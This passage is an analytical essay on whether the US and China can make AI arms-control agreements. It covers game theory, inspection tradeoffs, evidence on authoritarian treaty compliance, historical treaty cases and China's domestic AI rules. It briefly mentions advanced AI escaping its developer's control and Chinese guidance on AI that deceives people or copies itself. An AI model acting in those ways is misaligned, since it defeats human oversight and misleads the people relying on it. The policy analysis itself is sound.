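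Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. This would be correct if an adversary valued mutual restraint no more than a race. But a government can want to change the world order and still want to avoid an accident that would destroy its own position, so the argument is weaker against agreements to prevent accidents and terrorism than against limits on military power.

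The third difference is how much outsiders can see. Suppose journalists, company filings and leaks would reveal a secret AI programme 15 percent of the time in an open society and 5 percent of the time in a closed one. With a detection threshold of 11 percent, only the open society could make a credible promise without inspections, even if both governments had the same intentions.

Uncertainty about a rival's politics can help states reach an agreement. Vaynman argues that new leaders and other political upheavals make agreements more likely, because states that had expected the worst become less sure and risk a deal with strict monitoring. Before the 1987 missile treaty, American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity. If Vaynman is right, long-serving leaders may be harder to make deals with,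 partly because their rivals think they know what those leaders want.

### When each side prefers restraint

All this assumes that each country would cheat if it were sure of getting away with it, which may be wrong for some AI risks. Suppose racing alone is dangerous enough to cut the racing country's payoff from 5 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each country now prefers to restrain itself if the other does, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if the other races, because 1 is more than 0.

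Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither side needs the threat of punishment to cooperate, but both may race because each expects the other to. With these payoffs, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Hotlines, visits and shared test results could be enough to create that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would do little without a way to detect cheating.

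The game the United States and China are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks that very advanced AI would escape its developer's control is in something like a stag hunt. A leader who expects to control it, and to gain power over other countries by having it first, is in a prisoner's dilemma with a large prize. If the two leaders disagree, the one who worries about losing control would have to guard against the one who doesn't.

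### Inspections and military secrets

States make few arms control agreements, which is puzzling if even modest detection can sustain one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak.

Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections must detect 22 percent of cheating to deter it, but expose dangerous secrets once they are thorough enough to detect 15 percent. In that case, no agreement is possible. If better procedures kept inspections safe up to a detection rate of 30 percent, any rate from 22 to 30 percent would work.

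Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The earlier result, that a large enough prize makes restraint impossible, depends on the simple game's assumption that a cheat always gets a year's head start. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see the cheating at once and respond as it would have done without an agreement, so it would have lost nothing by signing. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as its probability. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

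The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself.

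The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on narrower inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a neutron detector on the warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned.

Iraq is the most informative case on political systems. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his personal security, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A closed government may therefore comply with an agreement but find it too dangerous to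 prove that it has. This supports the sceptics' view that such governments make difficult partners. But Iraq's resistance was weak evidence that it was cheating, and the United States had given it good reason to fear inspectors.

AI is likely to have a severe version of this problem. A state that lets inspectors list its cyber weapons may lose the use of them, because its rival can then fix the flaws they exploit, whereas artillery shells still work after inspectors count them. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect states to resist such inspections, and they note that great powers have never accepted monitoring as intrusive as the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of smaller powers. American companies would also worry that inspectors might pass the companies' methods to Chinese competitors only a few months behind. China might worry more about what inspectors would learn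 about its surveillance and censorship.

A neutral inspector could report whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret, but each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the inspection body. Better sensors could reduce the need for inspectors, as satellites did for missile silos. However, Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internals and reach a conclusion that all other experts would accept. Measuring chips and electricity may be easier than judging a model, and an agreement could rely mainly on those measurements.

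### Telling military AI from civilian AI

The problem is worse when inspectors cannot tell weapons from ordinary products. Vaynman and Volpe, whose "dead zone" argument came up earlier, classify technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets an inspector might see.

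| | Used for a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | Warships: possible with spying or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones: the "dead zone" |

Many countries accept nuclear inspections because these reveal little about the rest of their forces. A technology can also become easier or harder to limit by agreement over time. Missiles became easier to identify as weapons once the superpowers put them in silos, while satellites became harder to limit. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and the United States was confident that it could spot Soviet weapons in orbit, so the two sides could ban nuclear weapons there without inspections. By the late 1970s armies and companies used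 satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one. The superpowers tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, and at one point the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon.

AI looks like an extreme case of both problems. A bank and an air force can use the same model, and more banks and air forces are using such models.

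Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart depends on a country's political system as well as the technology. If a government can direct private companies and its civilian and military industries are closely linked, foreigners will find it harder to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian. In Kot's account, the United States from the 1990s approved exports to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As civilian and military users became harder to separate, it moved towards restricting advanced chips for the whole country.

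This account of American fears is plausible, but it rests on one case, and Kot warns against contrasting American free markets too sharply with Chinese state control. Fujimoto and Benz note that American defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military systems. China could reasonably have the same doubts about American models.

Governments could regulate AI without separating its military and civilian uses by limiting what each other's militaries do with it, rather than which AI systems those militaries own. For example, they could agree not to use AI to attack hospitals. They would not have to inspect models, but they would usually detect a breach only after the damage was done.

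Rival states could also limit the most powerful AI for everyone. In a footnote about the 1930s, Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell a truck from a troop carrier, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on large training runs would work in a similar way but might cost much less, because many companies use AI but few can train a frontier model. Inspectors would only have to visit the largest data centres and would not have to find out what each model was for. A high cap would cost the civilian economy little but leave many dangerous models unrestricted. A lower cap would cover more of them but also block more of the models that hospitals and drug developers want.

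## Whether authoritarian governments break treaties more often

The critics' third premise is that authoritarian governments lack the norms and domestic checks that make other governments keep international rules. If so, they should break more of their agreements than democracies do, but nobody knows how often either group breaks them. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, notes that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and it is far from clear what to count. A government that leaves a foreign embassy alone for a year could be counted as complying once or 365 times. Researchers have therefore studied things they can count, such as signatures, votes, threats and currency restrictions, and much of this evidence bears on compliance only indirectly.

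### Signing and voting

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) found that democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form a preferential trade agreement, and that pairs of democracies were about four times as likely to form one as pairs of autocracies. The study covered pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992 and scored each country from −10 (highly autocratic) to 10 (highly democratic). It estimated each pair's chance of entering an agreement in the following year, controlling for the size of the two economies, the trade and distance between them, and their alliances and military disputes.

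Their explanation is that voters can't easily tell why prices have risen. The world economy may be to blame, or the government may have raised tariffs to please an industry, so even a leader who has done no favours can lose office in a downturn. A trade agreement helps such a leader because other members will complain loudly if the government breaks it, which alerts voters. Leaders who depend on elections gain the most from this. Such complaints would be much less useful for exposing a secret weapons programme, since foreign governments can't complain about violations they can't detect.

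Bilateral treaties show the opposite pattern. *Regime Type and Bilateral Treaty Formalization* (Garriga 2009) found that pairs of autocracies were more likely than other pairs to sign them. Garriga's explanation is that a leader with fewer people to satisfy at home can accept a wider range of terms. Autocracies are therefore not generally reluctant to sign treaties. Neither result covers what governments do after they sign.

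Tobias Risse's research on arms control is closer to dual-use technology. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, Risse used UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016 and coded 1,178 resolutions by hand. More democratic states gave more support to conventional arms control, whoever proposed it. Support for nuclear arms control had no overall link with democracy, but democracies supported nuclear proposals from other democracies more than those from non-democracies.

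A government gives up very little when it votes in the General Assembly, so this is weak evidence of what it would be willing to give up. Still, the nuclear result suggests that democracies judge a proposal partly by who makes it. An AI proposal from Beijing might get little support from Western governments even if its terms were good.

According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Risse also found that smaller states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival, because major powers can shape the terms in their own favour. Rivalry between two major powers made no substantial difference to their support. So a state's position in the world affects its attitude to arms control, whatever its political system.

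### Punishment at home

The claim about domestic checks depends on audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for breaking commitments. Political scientists long assumed that democracies were better at imposing these costs, but senior officials in authoritarian governments can also punish a leader if they can plot without the leader's police finding out and expect to keep their jobs afterwards. Both conditions held in the Soviet Union in 1964. Khrushchev did not control the secret police, the plotters secured its cooperation, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts after his fall.

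One test is how governments respond to military threats. If a foreign government believes that a leader would be punished at home for backing down, it should take that leader's threats seriously and be less likely to respond with military action. The figures below are estimates for disputes between 1946 and 1999, adjusted for military power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake.

| Who made the threat | Estimated chance that the target responded militarily |
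|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Monarchy in which a ruling family shares power | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

On average, democracies have kept treaties better than autocracies, but only because the average for autocracies includes personalist and unstable regimes. Stable single-party states have kept treaties as well as democracies, and this result holds when China or the Soviet Union is removed from the data.

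These are threats, though, and a leader who backs down from a threat does so in public, whereas one who breaks a treaty in secret may have the full support of the few officials who know. Party elders who would remove a leader for backing down over a disputed border, for example, might welcome a hidden AI programme.

In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) studied treaties directly and classified authoritarian governments more finely than earlier researchers had. Most types differed little or not at all from democracies in reaching or keeping agreements. The exception was "bossism", Chyzh's term for a regime with a ruling party that one person dominates. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Governments of every type were also less likely to comply when the other party was a boss, so bosses' agreements fail partly because their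 partners break them too.

This is the best statistical support for the critics' third premise, but it supports a narrower version, that the problem is the concentration of power in one person. Most authoritarian governments don't concentrate power to that degree. For China, much depends on whether Xi Jinping has become a boss or still has to satisfy senior party officials. Scholars disagree about this, and the threat data can't settle it because they end in 1999, before either Xi or Putin led his country.

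Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, study the question through an experiment with about 2,000 senior officials who carry out treaties. The officials work in ministries and agencies in ten countries, including democracies and autocracies. They consider hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, the values they express, how they are enforced and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. The experiment measures how these differences affect the officials' preference for complying.

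The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect the two groups to be closer on technical treaties that respect states' autonomy and that most other autocracies obey. These are predictions, so they don't count for or against the premise. If they are right, China should find it easier to keep an agreement on testing models for dangerous abilities than one on free speech. However, the officials who answer surveys rarely decide whether to start a secret weapons programme. The researchers also write that nobody has investigated the question systematically, which seems to give Chyzh's work slightly too little credit.

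### The selection effect

All comparisons of how often governments break treaties suffer from selection bias, because states mainly sign treaties they would have obeyed anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about a school board member. She attends fifteen school orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears very few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Similarly, states may rarely break treaties because few of the treaties they sign are hard to obey.

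Selection can also make two political systems look different when they behave identically. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship consider the same ten treaties, and each would keep the same six and break the other four. The democracy's parliament refuses to ratify the four that the country would break, so it joins six and keeps them all. The dictatorship joins all ten, because joining brings praise and perhaps some aid, and breaks four. The democracy's compliance rate is 100 percent and the dictatorship's is 60 percent, though they do the same thing in all ten areas.

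Chyzh's bosses, who sign more and comply less, look similar to the dictator in this example. Chyzh models signing and compliance together, which should remove some of the distortion. In any case, the dictator is a worse partner in one respect, because other governments can infer less from his signature about what he will do.

There is some evidence that governments are more careful about signing a treaty when someone at home could enforce it. *Making Promises, Keeping Promises* (2015) finds that states where many children worked often did not ratify a treaty against child labour if domestic enforcement was likely.

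The clearest demonstration of selection comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). By accepting Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, members promise not to restrict payments for current foreign transactions, such as imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. The treaty looks very effective in these data, because countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for those that had not.

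But countries that accepted the article changed their behaviour before signing. The share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years beforehand, and in those four years they behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged this by urging members to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After correcting for hidden reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein found that signing itself did little to constrain governments.

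Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagree in *The constraining power of international treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain those that join. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they still found a large effect, close to an earlier estimate by Simmons. They think the difference between the two results comes mostly from the choice of statistical model. If they are right, the same data can show a large effect or almost none depending on the model, which is not very reassuring.

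*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical tests of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful estimate, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compares members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. Members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65 percent for non-members. At those constant rates, the chance over ten years would be about 11 percent for members and 50 percent for non-members.

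A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that, so the matching may not capture which governments want one. Still, hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty's record is also impressive. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Many members have been dictatorships. Two of them, Iraq and Libya, ran secret programmes, but neither finished a weapon.

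Selection also limits what we can infer from past compliance about harder agreements. Downs and colleagues show that deeper treaties, which demand more of states, need heavier punishments. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain one of much more than 37 percent.

Several famous arms treaties were shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. The second would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The 1991 START treaty was deeper, cutting the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. But the Soviet Union collapsed that year, so nobody knows how many weapons it would otherwise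 have kept. The Soviet Union's good record of complying with the first agreement is therefore weak evidence that China would comply with a tight limit on AI.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Treaties may have little effect regardless of who signs them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 best. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. The exception for finance conflicts with von Stein's doubts about the finance treaty discussed above, but pooling many studies should reduce the influence of any one statistical model.

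In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary of the findings for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no link with effectiveness. Treaties negotiated in larger groups seemed less effective.

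The treaty with the most harmful effects was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour apparently rose. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. This fits the critics' picture of authoritarian governments. But not all human rights treaties fail. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* reports that the UN treaty on discrimination against women significantly improved women's rights, while the treaties on torture and civil rights had no significant effect on torture or extrajudicial killing. This may be because a repressive government can give women more rights without losing power, but relies on violence against its opponents.

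The result on oversight is a problem for anyone who hopes that inspection will make an AI agreement work. I would not read too much into it, however, because the review left out agreements between only two countries, including the American and Soviet missile treaties. "Oversight" also covers very different arrangements, from a committee commenting on governments' reports about themselves, as under many human rights treaties, to a rival's officers counting warheads.

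### Eight cases

The historical cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they show details that statistics leave out, such as who could check on whom and how much a government could gain by cheating.

| Agreement | Parties' regimes | Inspection | Benefit from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | US, Britain, France: democracies. Italy: soon fascist. Japan: parliamentary, later under military influence | None | Moderate: heavier ships | Japan and Italy cheated; two American carriers were overweight; Japan left in 1936 |
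| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All kinds; Soviet Union: one-party | None | High if secret | Soviet Union built a huge programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Syria, from 2013 | Personalist | Declared sites | High in a civil war | Gave up its declared stockpile; hid some weapons and kept using gas |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Russia, from 1997 | Weak democracy, then personalist | Declared sites | Low for old stocks, higher for assassination | Destroyed its declared stockpile; later accused of using nerve agents |
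| INF Treaty, 1987 | US: democracy. Soviet Union: one-party, then Russia | On-site until 2001 | Low at first, higher later | Both destroyed their missiles; Russia later built a banned one; US left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | US: democracy. Russia: personalist | On-site until 2020 | Moderate | Both met the limits; Russia suspended the treaty in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol: CFC-11 | Nearly all states; China: one-party | No inspectors, but air sampling | High for factories, low for the state | Emissions rose in eastern China, then fell after exposure |
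| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran: authoritarian. US and three European states: democracies. Also Russia and China | Very intrusive | High | Iran largely complied; US left in 2018; Iran then broke the limits |

The Washington treaty limited the size of warships and relied on governments to report that size honestly. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's judgement that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than announced. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. It justified the difference with a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also include the battleship *Yamato* among their examples because it weighed nearly twice what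 Japan had announced, but Japan started building the ship in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

Some scholars blame most treaty breaches on vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. Japan's naval treaty with the United States was vague about what counted as a "naval base", but its weight limit was clear, and Japan still built ships that exceeded it by a fifth. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

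The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, and the Soviet breach of it is the worst on this list. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet it expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the truth only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

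The American record under this treaty is much better, but it also illustrates selection, because President Nixon had ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. A democracy also helped keep inspections out of the treaty after the world had learned what happened without them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would expose defence and commercial secrets and still miss cheats.

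The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, with mixed results. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but kept others back. International investigators later blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin in 2017. Inspectors could visit the sites Syria had declared, but a surprise inspection of other sites requires a request from a member state, and none made one. Russia then used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the investigation that had assigned blame.

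Russia finished destroying about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons in 2017, with inspectors watching. The United States, which had a smaller stockpile, took until 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. But in 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent, and in 2020 German tests found a similar agent in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both. It may have destroyed its declared stockpile but kept a small amount of nerve agent because a few grams are much easier to hide than 40,000 tonnes.

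The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and carried out on-site inspections until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. According to American intelligence, Russia began to develop a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s and first tested it in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had helped prevent violations, though they covered only listed sites and one missile factory on each side, so they might have missed the new missile anyway. Russia also had a new reason to want such missiles, because China and other neighbours not bound by the treaty had built many of them.

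New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both met the limit by the 2018 deadline, and they carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and suspended the treaty the following year, though it promised to stay within the limits. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) treats the treaty's expiry in February 2026 as one result of growing international tension. Russia behaved badly, but it refused inspections openly, so Washington knew at once that it could no longer check whether Russia was complying.

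The case of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, is the only one in which the cheats were probably private companies. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to end production by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists later traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

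There is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or wanted these emissions. The breach shows that a powerful one-party state can fail to control its companies. Emissions later fell, which shows that such a state can rein companies in when foreigners have the evidence and it has little reason to protect the culprits. Beijing would probably be less helpful if the companies were making something the army wanted. The original treaty was also fairly easy to keep. Downs and colleagues note that most of the early cuts in this family of gases came before the protocol was ratified.

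### When democracies leave

The United States, a democracy, left the Iran nuclear deal while the International Atomic Energy Agency was repeatedly reporting that Iran, an authoritarian state, was within the main limits. Under the deal, Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges, and other governments had lifted sanctions. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this each time. When President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, he objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles.

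Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. It began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). By then each side could say that the other had broken its word, but the United States had done so first.

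A defender of the critics' argument could reply that the Iran nuclear deal was only a political commitment, which the Senate never ratified, and that the next president was free to drop it. That is a fair point, at least under American law, but it did not help Iran, which had already given up its uranium. The form of the deal also matters for AI because a president who wanted a quick deal with China would probably choose the same one.

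Ratification doesn't prevent withdrawal, either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. Before then, the treaty had guided American missile defence policy for more than two decades, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because Russia had never joined it and they feared a Russian attack.

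The landmine case partly supports the critics, because the treaty restricted the states that obeyed it while leaving their most dangerous neighbour free. But once those states thought the treaty was making them less safe, they were able to withdraw legally and publicly.

Leaving a treaty openly does less damage to the other side than cheating in secret, because the other side gets a warning and can respond. The Soviet Union had years to build germ weapons while its rivals believed the treaty was working. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before withdrawing from the missile defence treaty. The difference is smaller when the other side has already made concessions that are slow to undo, as Iran had.

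Democracies also break treaty rules without leaving the treaty. Downs and colleagues list breaches of GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, including European payments to oilseed producers, American quotas on sugar and Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports. In these cases, governments broke the rules because of voters and industries at home. Courts, newspapers and elections can make a government keep its promises, but they can also make it break a promise that hurts a group with enough votes.

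### Regime type or inspection

The most useful comparison in the table is between the Soviet Union's conduct under two treaties in the late 1980s. It destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while American inspectors watched, but continued to develop germ weapons, which nobody was inspecting. Inspection can explain why it kept one treaty and broke the other, whereas its political system and leader can't, because they were the same in both cases. The treaties differed in other ways, though. The missile treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and the Soviet Union got nothing comparable for giving up germ weapons.

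Regime type explains cheating better when there are no inspectors. Under the Washington treaty, Japan and Italy broke the rules far more seriously than Britain or the United States. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale and the United States apparently did not. A democracy would find it hard to keep a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees out of the press for nearly twenty years, so closed governments probably need more inspection.

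Syria shows that inspection is not enough to prevent violations. Inspectors and investigators learned a great deal about its chemical attacks, and the United States twice bombed Syrian targets in response, but Russia protected the government from UN penalties. The military benefit of using gas apparently outweighed the consequences. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding that enforcement matters and oversight alone does not, as well as the game theory of self-enforcing agreements, in which detection deters violations only if a penalty follows.

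I think the third premise is partly right. Authoritarian governments, especially those dominated by one person, seem more likely to cheat in secret when they expect to get away with it. But the premise is wrong if it means they cheat regardless of inspection and penalties, since the Soviet Union, Russia and Iran kept to burdensome limits for years while inspectors were checking.

Eight cases can't establish this with much confidence. They differ in regime, inspection, benefit from cheating and likely punishment. Even if each of these four factors had only two possible values, there would be sixteen combinations, twice the number of cases. The cases are also famous, and treaties often become famous because someone broke them. In addition, a government that plans to cheat is less likely to let inspectors in, so some of the apparent benefit of inspection may come from the kinds of governments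 that accept it, or the kinds of weapons they accept it for.

The record may also understate how often closed governments break treaties. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians expose many breaches by democracies, but the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known largely because of one defector. If similar programmes stayed secret, the governments running them have been counted as compliant.

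## How China and other authoritarian states regulate AI at home

Domestic rules are a more direct test than treaties of whether authoritarian governments share the norms behind AI rules, because they show what these governments restrict when no other country is asking them to. China has regulated its AI companies in more detail than almost any other country, but most of its binding rules concern what AI products may show the Chinese public.

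### The rules in force

China regulates different kinds of AI through separate laws, regulations and mandatory standards rather than a single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on writing and enforcing these rules, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, while other ministries handle industry, research ethics and market supervision. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, under a commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

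| Rule | Who must do what | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, 2022 | Services that could sway public opinion must file details of their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launch | CAC | Warning, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Generative-AI measures, 2023 | Companies offering such services to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file the model | Provincial, then national CAC | Warning, suspension, penalties under other laws |
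| Labelling rules, 2025 | AI services must mark their output visibly and in the file's metadata; platforms must look for the marks | CAC, police, telecoms and broadcasting regulators | Penalties under other laws |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Network operators must protect their systems and remove illegal content | CAC, police and other agencies | Up to 10 million yuan for a company |
| Research ethics review, 2023 | Developers of sensitive AI must put projects before an ethics committee; some need a second review by outside experts | The developer's own committee, then ministries | Penalties under other laws |
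| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Developers and users should assess and reduce a wide range of risks | Nobody | None |

The filing of generative models is the most demanding of these. A company first tests its model against a national specification, whose 2024 version lists 31 risks. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering all of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of a sample of those. The provincial CAC office reviews the results and can run its own tests before the national office decides. This is officially a filing, but it works like a licence because a company can't launch its service without it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

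The Cybersecurity Law has the largest fines. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 raises them and affirms the state's support for AI development, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Mondaq reports that the maximum is now 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual. Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million, or a little over 1 percent of what Z.ai earned in 2025. The amendment also adds grounds for reducing penalties, according to the IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advice service. The law's new article on AI creates no binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and follows Chinese policy.

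The safety framework covers the most dangers but has the least legal force. China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version in 2024 and has updated it every September since. Version 2.0 sorted risks into five levels by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). It also included more than 30 safety measures, such as a way to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 added AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

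A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but voluntary documents can become binding in practice in China without new legislation. TC260's 2024 test specification was also formally only guidance, yet the CAC's offices used it to decide which chatbots could launch.

### Party control and public safety

The filing system mainly guards against the 31 risks listed in that specification. They include subversion, threats to national unity and other breaches of "core socialist values", along with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. Hacking and making pathogens are not among them. A separate passage tells companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark. Human Rights in China (2026) describes the resulting political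 and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive.

Some rules both protect the public and help keep the party in power. Labels on AI-generated content help people recognise a faked video of a relative asking for money, and help the police trace a rumour about a party official. The ethics rules require stricter review of systems that can mobilise the public and of highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's health. Other rules have little to do with keeping the party in power. For instance, a regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parents' consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

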